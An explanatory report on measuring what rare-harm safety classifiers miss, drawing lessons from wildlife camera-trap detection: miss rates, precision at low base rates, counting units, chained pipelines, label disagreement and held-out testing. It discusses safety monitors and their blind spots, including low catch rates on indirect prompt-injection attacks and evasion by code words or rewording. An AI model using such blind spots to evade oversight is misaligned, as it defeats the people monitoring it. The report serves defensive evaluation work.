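# How to measure what rare-harm detectors miss, with lessons from wildlife camera traps

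## What camera traps and safety classifiers have in common

A safety classifier is a model that scores text, images or another model's internal activity for signs of harm. Companies that run chatbots and messaging services use them to find, for example, a request for help with a weapon or a message from a user in danger. Nearly all of the traffic is harmless. A classifier is a rare-harm detector when its target is this rare and missing it can have serious consequences. The number of true cases it misses is the hardest thing to measure, because normally nobody reviews what it did not flag.

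Wildlife biologists face a similar problem when they run image classifiers over millions of pictures from unattended cameras. They have measured in some detail what those classifiers miss at unfamiliar places, at night, and among rare species and young animals. Their results can guide the testing of a rare-harm detector if the two kinds of system are alike in the relevant ways.

### Camera traps and their software

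A camera trap is a fixed camera, usually mounted on a tree, that takes pictures automatically when a sensor, typically passive infrared, detects moving heat. At night, many models use an infrared flash, which produces greyscale pictures. The cameras in *Data from three camera trapping pilots in the Amsterdam Water Supply Dunes* took five images per trigger, and the researchers set the sensor to medium sensitivity as a compromise between false triggers and no triggers at all.

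Many camera-trap images are useless. Wind or heat rising from the ground can set off the sensor, and an animal may leave the frame before the burst of pictures ends (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*). In *Fox on the Run*, a field comparison of three camera models, only 579 of 1,768 images (33%) were true positives. The study was about predators, but most of the animals were deer (375, compared with 25 pine martens and 6 foxes). The budget model also recorded 192 misses and the older model 274, compared with 8 for the control model, and software cannot find animals that the camera never photographed.

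For a long time, experts sorted all these pictures by hand. Many projects now use two models in sequence. The first is a general animal detector, usually MegaDetector, a free model that draws a box around each animal, person or vehicle without naming the species. Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user picks a threshold (Microsoft gives 0.15 to 0.3 as an example for animals) and treats any image with no box above it as empty. Outside evaluations listed in MegaDetector's user guide found that it caught between 63% and 99% of animals, across different versions, thresholds and places. The developers decline to give a single figure of their own and tell users to "try it in your environment!"

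The second model receives the part of the picture inside the box and names the animal. Google's SpeciesNet, for example, sorts animals into 2,498 categories after training on more than 65 million images. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet finds 99.4% of the animal images from camera-trap projects that its developers kept out of training. It gives a species name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names are right.

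Each fixed camera has its own background and mix of species. *Open Challenges in Generalizable Computer Vision for Ecology* (Beery, 2022) argues that a detector that only has to find "an animal" depends less on either than a single model that does everything. Cropping the picture to the animal also removes most of the scenery before a second model identifies the species. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) found that cropping raised a combined accuracy score, which counts rare species as much as common ones, by around 25%.

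A puma alarm, about as close as wildlife work comes to a rare-harm detector, shows how the first stage of a system can cause misses that the second cannot correct. *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* (Viswanathan, Bock and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 479 puma images and 955 others. A classifier working on whole images missed 33 pumas and raised 171 false alarms. Adding a detector to find and crop the animal first cut the misses to 12 and the false alarms to 8. But the detector had to pass on boxes even when it had not labelled them as animals. When the team passed on only the boxes labelled as animals, misses rose to 89, because the detector had found many of the pumas but mislabelled them, so they never reached the classifier.

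### Three forms of safety classifier

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) lists the common types of safety monitor: text classifiers trained for the job, language models that reason over a written policy, and probes.

Developers make the first kind by further training a language model, often a small one, on labelled examples until it outputs a harm score. It runs alongside the chatbot and scores requests, answers, or both. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that assesses each answer together with its request, since a harmful answer can look innocent on its own.

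The second kind needs no training. Someone gives a general-purpose model a description of the harm and the conversation to check, then asks for a verdict. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with three Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The models output yes or no directly, so there was no threshold to set. The drawback is that checking every conversation with a model as capable as the chatbot can double the cost.

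A probe scores a conversation using activations, the long list of numbers the chatbot computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages those sums over all the tokens to get one score. If the score is above the threshold, the probe flags the conversation. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Google now runs more elaborate probes on Gemini traffic.

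Developers also chain these models, much as biologists do. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a lightweight classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a more accurate one. This carries the same risk as the puma alarm, because a case dropped at the first stage never reaches the second.

The forms of classifier also differ in what they miss. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared several of them on plainly harmful requests and on indirect attacks, where the harmful instruction is inside material the chatbot reads. LlamaGuard, a purpose-trained classifier, caught 97% of the plainly harmful requests and 27% of the indirect attacks. A prompted Llama model caught 86% and 7%, and a probe caught 70% and 67%. A single detection rate for any of the three would depend mostly on the mix of cases in the test.

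### The shared structure

Both fields look for something rare in a stream too large for people to review in full. The Snapshot Serengeti project has some 11 million images, according to Birch and Morris, and its volunteers could not keep up with them. According to MegaDetector's introductory guide, ecologists often use its results to "just get rid of" the images it scores as almost certainly empty. Any animal in those images is lost from the study, with no sign of the error. Harmful chats can be missed in the same way, because normally nobody reviews the unflagged stream, which is everything that scores below the classifier's threshold.

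Camera traps and safety classifiers both use a score threshold fixed in advance. The puma alarm goes off at a score of 0.5, and Kramár and colleagues chose their probes' thresholds on one set of data and kept them unchanged for the test. *Reannotation-Free Automatic Recognition Methods for Empty Camera Trap Images* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a higher MegaDetector threshold misses more animals, while a lower one keeps more empty frames. The same tradeoff applies to detecting harmful conversations. A threshold is meaningful only for the model it was set for. The MegaDetector guide warns users not to reuse a version 4 threshold with version 5, because the two versions produce very different ranges of scores.

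Finally, training data tends to come from a few places. Beery and colleagues describe the usual task as training a model on "a few pilot locations" and then using it everywhere else. Google took the ordinary traffic for training its probes from one of its products, then tested the probes on traffic from another. In this report, a site is one camera location or, for a safety classifier, one source of traffic, such as a product, a customer, a language or a user group. Accuracy can vary widely between sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that one model's accuracy was above 90% at 161 of 546 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

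The analogy has limits. People can reword harmful messages to get past a classifier, whereas animals don't try to fool a camera. People who agree that a photograph shows a fox may still disagree about whether a conversation is harmful. A conversation also has no background that can be cropped out, as a photograph does. A wildlife result is therefore a reason to look for the same failure in a safety classifier, and each step of an evaluation needs a new check that the comparison holds.

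### The basic measures

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations, and 100 of them are harmful. A detector catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | about 10,000 | about 10,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Five measures come out of this table.

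- The base rate is the share of all items that are true cases: 100 in 10 million, or 0.001%.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The miss rate, also called the false-negative rate, is the rest: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags: about 10,000 of 9,999,900, or 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases: 80 of about 10,080, or 0.8%.

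The imaginary detector's flag rate of 0.1% is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and its predecessor flagged 0.38%.

Recall and the false-positive rate need to appear together, since it is easy to get a good score on either one alone. *When Benchmarks Lie* includes a detector that caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless text. Another flagged only 4.2% of harmless text but caught none of the harmful requests. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected at Google is more typical of a working system. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. Even a 0.7% rate would mean 70,000 false flags in 10 million conversations. Because attacks are so rare, the team counted an error on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss when it chose the threshold.

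Precision behaves differently from the other measures because it mixes the two columns of the table. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With recall *r* = 0.8, a false-positive rate *f* = 0.001 and a base rate of harmful items *b* = 0.00001, precision is 0.8%. If the same detector is tested on a set in which half the items are harmful, precision rises to 99.9%, even though recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged.

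A safety classifier's precision can be much lower when harm is rare than in a test where harmful cases are common. Tuzhykov (2026, *SITO*) tested a commercial text-safety service on 2,332 synthetic cases, about half of them harmful. On English social-engineering messages, which trick people into giving up money or access, recall was 92.5%, the false-positive rate 4.3% and precision 95.7%. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 18%. The sample was small, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound is 8%.

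The puma alarm went through the same change outdoors. A third of its test images showed pumas, and its precision on them was 98.3%. In the field it produced 98 false alarms in 12,436 triggers, or about 0.8%, the same false-positive rate as in the test. But pumas seldom came. If ten had visited in that time and the alarm had caught every one, fewer than one alarm in ten would have been right. The field run also provided little evidence about recall, because measuring a miss rate requires true cases, and these are few when the target is rare. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use the run as evidence about false triggers and reliability.

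Accuracy, the share of all items that the detector gets right, is nearly useless here. The imaginary detector makes about 10,020 errors in 10 million, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A detector that flags nothing makes only 100 errors, so its accuracy is higher, at 99.999%, even though it catches nobody. Accuracy was also misleading in the puma study, even though a third of the images showed pumas. An off-the-shelf detector that raised the alarm whenever it reported a "cat" missed 319 of the 479 pumas but was still 77% accurate.

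A detector with a precision of 0.8% can still be useful. Reviewers who read all 10,080 flagged conversations will find a true case in about every 126, compared with one in 100,000 if they read conversations at random. The 20 missed cases are much harder to find because they are spread among almost 10 million unflagged conversations, or about one in every 500,000.

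## Deciding what counts as a miss

The imaginary detector above missed 20 of 100 harmful conversations. To get that figure, someone had to choose conversations as the unit to count, assume that all 100 reached the detector, and know which ones were harmful. Each of these steps can change the miss rate substantially, even if the detector stays the same.

### Frames, bursts, visits and seasons

A camera trap usually takes several pictures of an animal. A passing fox might trigger two bursts of three frames each. If the software finds the fox in only one frame, it has missed five frames out of six, one burst out of two, and no visits. The fox may come back twenty times in a season, and a biologist who only wants to know whether foxes use the place needs the software to find a fox in just one frame from the whole season.

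An event is one real occurrence, such as one animal's visit, and researchers decide by convention where it ends. Kays, Hody and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical evaluation of the spatial scale and detection process*, merged pictures from the same camera if they were less than 60 seconds apart. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SATOYAMACT*, a dataset of mostly night-time wildlife images from rural Japan, allowed gaps of up to 120 seconds within a burst and up to 30 minutes within an event. Allowing a longer gap puts more pictures into each event, so the software has more chances to catch it and the miss rate falls.

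Counting frames gives the most weight to the animals that stay longest. While Kays and colleagues were running their cameras in a North Carolina forest, a branch fell near one camera, and deer fed on it for two days. A frame-level score counts feeding deer like these many times and counts a passing fox only once or twice.

Recall on chat traffic can also depend on whether misses are counted by message or by conversation. Suppose one conversation contains 90 harmful messages and nine others contain one each. A detector that flags the 90 and misses the other nine has a recall of 91% by message and 10% by conversation.

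### Several chances to catch the same event

Suppose the software catches an animal in any one frame with probability *p*, and the visit produces *K* frames. If the frames are independent, the software misses the visit only by failing *K* times in a row:

miss = (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* = 0.4 and *K* = 5, this is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so software that misses 60% of frames would miss only about 8% of visits.

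That is too optimistic to rely on, because whatever makes one frame hard usually affects the other frames from the same visit. If a fox is too far away or behind a bush in the first frame, it probably still is in the fifth. In the table below, the average *p* stays at 0.4 and only its variation between visits changes.

| Chance of a catch per frame | Average | Visits missed after five frames |
|---|---|---|
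| 0.4 at every visit | 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.7 at half of visits, 0.1 at the rest | 0.4 | 30% |
| 0.8 at half of visits, 0 at the rest | 0.4 | 50% |

In the last row, even five hundred frames would not help with half of the visits. This kind of variation always makes the miss rate higher than the formula gives, because the hard visits add more misses than the easy ones remove. Grouping the frames into visits and counting the missed visits directly is safer.

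A user who writes in code words, or in a language the detector handles badly, likewise gives it twenty chances to make the same mistake. False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and one flagged message is enough to flag a conversation, then it flags about 4.9% of harmless 50-message conversations (again assuming independence), or roughly 490,000 out of 10 million. A report that gives recall by conversation therefore also needs to give the false-positive rate by conversation.

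### Why ecologists can live with single misses

Ecologists can estimate what share of sites a species uses even when they overlook the species at some of them. The standard tool is the occupancy model, which *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) builds from repeated visits to the same sites.

Each site gets a history such as 01010, meaning that observers detected the species on the second and fourth of five visits. Write *ψ* for the probability that the species is present at a site, and *p* for the probability of detecting it on one visit if it is. The probability of the history 01010 is then

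*ψ*(1 − *p*)*p*(1 − *p*)*p*(1 − *p*)

A history of 00000 can come about in two ways. Either the species was there and every visit missed it, or it was never there:

*ψ*(1 − *p*)^5 + (1 − *ψ*)

The model multiplies these probabilities over all sites and finds the values of *ψ* and *p* that make the observed histories most likely. Sites with at least one detection show how often a visit to an occupied site detects nothing, and the model uses that rate to estimate how many of the sites without detections are occupied.

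MacKenzie and colleagues tried this on volunteers' records of frog and toad calls in Maryland. The volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 wetlands, or 34%. The model estimated that the toads were present at 49%, though with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Spring peepers, a small frog species, were much harder to overlook. The volunteers heard them at 83% of sites, and the model estimated that they were present at 85%.

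The correction depends on strong assumptions. The species must not arrive or leave during the survey, and nobody may report it where it is absent. Detection also has to be reasonably likely. MacKenzie and colleagues warn against trusting an estimate close to 100% when *p* is below 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits, because the model then can't distinguish sites where the species is absent from sites where it was present but missed. Kays and colleagues ran simulations in which *p* differed between cameras in ways the model did not account for, and the estimates became biased when the average *p* was below 0.3. The daily values they measured in the forest ran from 0.005 for grey foxes to 0.149 for deer, so all four of their species were in the range where estimates can be biased.

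False detections cause more error in these models than misses do. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which the error in the occupancy estimate depended far more on the classifier's precision than on its recall. So an ecologist might reasonably choose a cautious classifier that misses many animals.

A safety team often can't make that choice, because an occupancy model gives a proportion, not a list. Suppose a species lives at half of all sites and each visit detects it 40% of the time. If five visits to a site detect nothing, there is still a 7% chance that the species lives there. That is good enough for a toad survey, but a team that knew 7% of its unflagged accounts belonged to people in danger would still not know whom to help. The method could instead help estimate how common a harm is, provided that the detector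 rarely raises false alarms.

### Messages, conversations, accounts and campaigns

How many misses a safety team can tolerate depends on how quickly the harm is done. A detector has many chances to catch someone who harasses other users every day, and catching them at the tenth message still prevents later ones. But if it misses a single request for dangerous instructions, the person may already have everything they need.

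| Unit | What counts as a miss | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A harmful message with no flag | Blocking an answer before the user sees it |
| Conversation | A harmful conversation with no flag on any part of it | Requests that turn harmful over several turns |
| Account | A user with harmful activity and no flag in the period | Finding a person at risk or a repeat abuser |
| Campaign | A group of linked accounts with no flag on any of them | Organised fraud or other coordinated misuse |

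The choice of unit also changes the base rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. The rate is seven times as high when the unit is a person, so precision measured on messages can't be assumed to hold for people.

Smaller units can leave some harms out of the count. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, label whole conversations because some attacks build up gradually through steps that look harmless. Even a whole conversation can be too small a unit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where one conversation has subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one has a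 request that looks ordinary on its own. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" that carry the earlier signs forward for a limited time. If a test scores each message separately, one of these cases might contain no harmful message, so a detector could have perfect message-level recall and still overlook the person.

Larger units have the opposite weakness of making a catch too easy to claim. A flag on the fortieth message comes too late if the chatbot gave the dangerous answer at the tenth. Flagging one account in a campaign of twenty is a success only if investigators then find the other nineteen. For these units, the definition of a catch should include a deadline and the result the flag must lead to.

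### Recall along the chain

Like the puma alarm, any detector can catch only what reaches it. Most camera-trap studies have only the pictures, so they cannot tell how many animals passed without being photographed. In *Component processes of detection probability in camera-trap studies*, Findlay, Briers and White (2020) got around this by filming the camera traps themselves.

Researchers set up closed-circuit television (CCTV) at a woodland path in Scotland used by badgers and foxes, and in an English enclosure with two captive otters. The CCTV ran day and night, so it recorded every pass, including those the camera traps missed. The researchers could then check three steps separately: whether the heat sensor triggered, whether the animal was still in view when the camera started, and whether the first image showed its head.

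Camera traps missed animals at every step. In every combination of species and camera compared, at least 20% of passes failed to trigger the camera. Even at one metre, the fitted models gave a trigger probability of 69% for foxes and 58% for trotting badgers, and data loss exceeded 20% for all three species.

The next loss depended on how quickly the camera started recording. One model needed 2.4 seconds to start a video but only half a second to take a still. When an otter triggered it, the stills showed the otter 96% to 98% of the time and the videos 65% to 79%. Nearby animals were more likely to trigger the sensor, but when that model was set to video, they were also more likely to leave the frame before recording began.

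Detection was worst when an otter came out of the pond straight towards the cameras, with its wet fur close to the temperature of its surroundings. In 28 such passes, one video camera triggered 10 times (36%) and recorded the otter in 4 of those 10 (40%), so it captured 14% of passes. A perfect species classifier run on that camera's files would have had a recall of 100% but found only 4 of the 28 passes.

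A safety system has similar steps, each with its own way of losing a case.

| Step | Camera trap | Safety system |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The animal passes the camera | The system routes the traffic to the classifier |
| First response | The heat sensor triggers | A cheap first screen passes the case on |
| Recording | The animal is still in view | The classifier receives the full text, not a truncated part |
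| Recognition | The software finds and names the animal | The score reaches the threshold |
| Confirmation | A biologist accepts the record | A reviewer upholds the flag |

The recall of the whole chain is the product of the recall at each step. Suppose 80% of harmful conversations reach the classifier in full, the classifier flags 95% of those, and reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags. The system as a whole finds

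0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.68

or 68% of harmful conversations. A team that tested only the classifier would report a miss rate of 5%, when the true rate for the system is 32%. A perfect classifier would raise the system's recall only to 72%, whereas sending it every conversation in full would raise recall to 86%.

The multiplication is exact only if each figure comes from cases that passed the earlier steps. If reviewers uphold 99% of flags in a training exercise full of obvious cases, but far fewer of the ambiguous flags that a sensitive classifier sends them, then 99% is the wrong number to multiply by.

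Kays and colleagues put the steps and the repeated chances into one formula. If animals enter an area *N* times in a day, and each time a given camera photographs them with probability *r*, the chance of at least one picture that day is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

where *r* is itself a product of three steps. For raccoons, the chance of passing a given camera was 8%, the chance of triggering it was 61%, and the chance of appearing in the picture was 78%. Multiplied together, these give about 4% per visit to the plot. With two raccoon visits every three days on average, the daily chance of a picture was 2.5%. A camera that never failed would have raised this only to 5.2%, because most raccoons crossed the plot without passing that camera.

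The equivalent loss in a safety system is traffic that nobody sends to the classifier, perhaps because it comes from a new product or is in a file format the classifier can't read. No test of the classifier would show this. A team can look for it as Findlay and colleagues did, using a record that doesn't depend on the detector. The team can compare the list of all conversations with the list of those the classifier scored, or send known test cases in at the start of the chain and count how many come out as upheld flags.

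### When experts disagree about the truth

To count misses, an evaluator needs a reference label for each item, usually an expert's, that is treated as true. In wildlife work, these labels look very reliable on an animal's species but are less reliable on whether the picture contains an identifiable animal, which is what matters for misses.

Inoshita and colleagues had two experts label the same 1,000 image crops independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

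*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A *κ* of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the 639 crops where both experts named a species, they agreed 94.8% of the time and *κ* was 0.900. Over all 13 categories, including "unknown" and "no animal", they agreed on 77.7% of crops and *κ* was 0.687. Of the 223 disagreements, 190 (85%) involved "unknown" or "no animal", and the other 33 were about which species it was. The most common disagreement, with 50 cases, was between "unknown" and "sika deer".

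The higher figure leaves out every crop where either expert saw no identifiable animal. It is a fair measure of how well the experts tell a deer from a boar. The lower figure is more relevant to a study of misses.

Labels can also change after a second look. Inoshita and colleagues re-examined 1,863 crops they had marked as uncertain and assigned a species to many of them. Before the relabelling, a score that weights all species equally ranged from 0.38 to 0.79 across camera positions in one region. Afterward, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.88. They attribute the gain to clearer training examples, but the relabelling also changed the test items (one test set grew from 328 crops to 421), so the rise is not purely an improvement in the model.

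### Misses that the labels hide

Label errors distort a miss rate most when the labeller and the detector make the same mistakes. Suppose a test contains 100 harmful conversations. The labeller recognises 80 of them and marks the other 20, which are subtle, as harmless. The detector flags 72 of the 80 but only 4 of the 20. These labels give a miss rate of 10%, when the true rate is 24%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
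|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller recognised the harm | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Labeller overlooked the harm | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All harmful conversations | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The measured recall is 72 out of 80, or 90%, but the true recall is 76%. The evaluator therefore reports a miss rate of 10% instead of 24%, and counts the four subtle cases the detector caught as false alarms. If the detector had done equally well on both groups, it would have flagged 18 of the 20 subtle cases and the measured recall would have been correct. The measured recall is too high because the subtle cases were hard for both the labeler and the detector.

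A common fix is to recheck the items where the label and the detector disagree. Santoro and colleagues did this and found that 370 of 1,357 rechecked "empty" labels needed changing. Rechecking these items improves the labels, but it can't reveal an animal that both the expert and the detector overlooked. In the example, it would recover the four flagged conversations and leave the other 16 marked harmless. Measured recall would then be 76 out of 84, slightly above 90% and a little further from the true recall than before. To find the 16, someone has to recheck conversations that both the labeller and the detector passed as harmless.

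Datasets can have this problem built in. Inoshita and colleagues' crops all come from boxes that MegaDetector had scored at 0.5 or above, so their data cannot be used to measure how many animals MegaDetector missed. Similarly, a safety test set made from conversations that an earlier classifier flagged cannot be used to measure how many harmful conversations that classifier missed.

Labellers can also mark harmless items as harmful, which makes a detector look worse than it is. The effect is large when harm is rare. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a labeller who recognises all 100 but wrongly marks 1% of the rest adds 99 false "harmful" labels. A detector that catches 80 of the harmful conversations and correctly flags none of the 99 mislabelled ones then has a measured recall of 40% (80 of 199), although its true recall is 80%.

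### Disagreement about harm

Some conversations are as hard to label as a blurred photograph because the text is too short to show what the person meant. In others, the meaning is clear, but it is hard to decide whether it counts as harm.

Berlin and Swanda, at Cisco, tried to settle what counts as harmful with very detailed rules. Their definition of harassment alone is over 300 lines long. They had human annotators label the intent behind 392 conversations from a safety benchmark, then compared three annotators' labels. Per 1,000 conversations, the three were not unanimous on 23 for hate speech, 43 for harassment and 301 for non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs. Some errors occurred because annotators put a conversation under a neighbouring category without also marking it as non-violent crime.

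Three language models given the same rules agreed more often, especially on non-violent crime, where they failed to agree on 84 per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda therefore recommend that models apply rules that people set. This makes labels more consistent, but models can agree with one another and still be wrong. If the labeller and the detector are both language models, they may also miss the same subtle cases, which would raise measured recall, as in the example above.

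Models do not always agree either. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several on BeaverTails, a public set of safety examples, and found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the items. Disagreement depends on how hard the items are. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a *κ* of 0.55 between people judging prompts as harmful or safe, but the prompts were deliberately chosen borderline cases that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. Agreement would be higher on ordinary traffic, but many of a good detector's misses are likely to be among borderline prompts like these.

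More expertise does not necessarily help. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences in the ratings come from the replies and close to 0 when they come from the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities the psychiatrists rated, below a common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

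Some of the psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each explained a coherent approach. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. An average of their scores would match nobody's clinical judgement. OpenAI reports better agreement among its own clinicians, who reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

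Both results are about the quality of a chatbot's reply. A detector that looks for users in danger needs a label for the user's state, which may be even harder to judge from text. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. A test set can realistically record whether a message contains signs of risk that trained people recognise, but not whether the person was going to come to harm, so a miss rate based on it should not be presented as the share of such people the detector missed.

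Evaluators also have to decide whose behaviour the label describes. Berlin and Swanda give each conversation two labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. If a user asks for help with a crime and the chatbot refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. If the detector doesn't flag that conversation, a company looking for repeat abusers would count it as a miss, but a company that only wants to stop harmful answers would not. The same detector would therefore have different miss rates on the same traffic.

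When expert reviewers still disagree after the rules are clear, it is better to report the disagreement than to settle it by majority vote. Suppose reviewers all agree that 100 conversations are harmful and are split on another 40. The detector flags 90 of the agreed cases and 14 of the disputed ones. Recall is 90% on the agreed cases, but 74% (104 out of 140) if the disputed cases also count as harmful. Reporting only the 90% leaves out the cases that reviewers found hardest to judge and that the detector flagged least often.

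## Testing on sites the detector has never seen

Evaluators usually split their labelled items at random, training the model on perhaps 80% of them and testing it on some of the rest. Fergus, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *Democratising Camera Trap AI*, tested a detector of British mammals and birds this way. The detector failed to find anything in 8 of 4,820 test images, a miss rate of 0.17%.

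They warn that the test images came from the same sites and cameras as the training images, so the 0.17% figure doesn't show how the model would do anywhere else. The same research group also trained a detector of the same design on African animals. Fergus (2026) ran it on pictures from three countries that had supplied none of its training data, and it missed the animal in about a quarter of them (*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*). The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models had different training data and faced different animals, but the 0.17% is still not a sound basis for planning a survey.

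### What a random split lets through

Camera traps take bursts of nearly identical frames. Suppose each burst has five frames and a random split puts 80% of all frames into training. Each test frame has four near copies, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so the model has trained on almost the same picture for about 99.8% of the test frames.

Even after near copies are removed, images from one camera still share a background, which stays the same for months or years. Suppose 90% of the animals at one camera are deer and 90% at another are badgers. A model that recognised only the two backgrounds would score 90% on a random split, but at a third camera it would be guessing. It would also miss every badger at the deer camera, so it would score well overall while failing on the cases that are rare at a site.

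### How to hold out whole sites

A held-out site test keeps every item from the tested site out of training and tuning. It has four steps.

1. Group the items by event, so that all the frames from one visit stay together.
2. Set aside whole sites for the final test before training anything.
3. Set aside other sites for tuning, which includes choosing when to stop training, which version of the model to keep, and the threshold.
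4. Report recall and the false-positive rate for each test site, and say which site was worst.

With only a few sites, an evaluator can hold out each one in turn and train a new model on the others every time.

Grouping by event takes work when files have lost their dates and camera names. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, built a classifier of British animals from an archive of 48,364 images, only 38% of which had usable information in their filenames. To group the rest, Fergus compared every pair of images in two ways. A vision model turned each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of two lists measured how alike the images were, with 1 as the maximum. A 64-bit fingerprint of each image gave a cruder comparison. Two images went into the same group if they shared a camera and time, or if

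similarity ≥ 0.92, or (fingerprints differ by at most 2 bits and similarity ≥ 0.80)

The fingerprint was unreliable on its own because it linked unrelated pictures that were very dark or overexposed. The procedure produced 27,357 groups, and each group went as a whole into training, tuning or testing.

This dealt with near copies but not with familiar backgrounds, since between 16% and 18% of the held-out images still shared a camera view with a training image. Fergus therefore also tested on pictures from MammalWeb, a British citizen-science project, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidates (4.8%) were exact copies of images in the archive. Most of those copies were in the training set.

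Deleting every sequence that contained a copy left 20,212 images. But 25 of the 51 MammalWeb contributors had supplied at least one copy, and their other images might have come from cameras that the model had trained on. Fergus therefore made a stricter test using only images from the other 26 contributors. All three related models scored about 90% on it, so in this case the shared cameras had probably not inflated the scores much. However, the stricter test had only 1,850 images and no muntjac or red squirrels. A team that holds out whole sites to look for a rare harm may likewise find that some sites contain no true cases.

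Tuning can leak information too. Fergus had already used the MammalWeb pictures to choose between two animal detectors, which found about 97% and 84% of the animals. The choice was sensible, but Fergus acknowledges that it made the test not entirely independent of the system's design. Choosing a threshold on the test sites has the same effect. In use, the threshold is set before traffic from a new site arrives.

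The fourth step matters because large sites can hide small ones. Suppose a detector gets these results on three held-out products.

| Product | True cases | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 855 | 95% |
| B | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| C | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 931 | 93% |

The overall miss rate is 7%, but on product C it is 60%. Some of that difference could be chance, because there are only 20 cases, but the overall figure alone gives no reason to look at product C.

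### The first controlled measurement

In 2018, Beery and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses at cameras it has not seen. They used 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest and randomly assigned ten locations to training, one to tuning and nine to testing. At the ten training locations, they trained on images from even-numbered days and kept those from odd-numbered days for a second test.

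This gave them one test on new days at familiar cameras and another at new cameras. Alternating the days kept the seasons the same in training and testing. When they tried splitting the data at a single date, changes in vegetation and animals made the test harder for reasons unrelated to location. They also saved two versions of each model, one chosen using tuning images from the familiar cameras and the other using images from the extra new camera, and used each version for the matching test.

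The table gives the share of animal images that the classifier got wrong.

| Input | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Whole images, using the most confident frame in a sequence | 17.70% | 34.53% |
| Crop around the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Crops, using the most confident frame in a sequence | 7.06% | 15.77% |

The error rate roughly doubled at new cameras in every row. Cropping lowered the error rate at new cameras to about that of whole images at familiar ones, but moving to a new location still raised the error on single crops by 140%, compared with 115% on single whole images. People drew the boxes for these crops, so the figures exclude the errors an automatic detector would add by missing animals. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests and probably does not explain the rise in error.

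Beery and colleagues also estimated how much training data would make up for the higher error at new cameras. On cropped images, reaching a 5.33% error for a species took about 500 training examples at familiar cameras and about 10,000 at new ones, or 20 times as many. They read these numbers off lines fitted through widely scattered points (the average *r*² was 0.261), so the factor of 20 is a rough guide.

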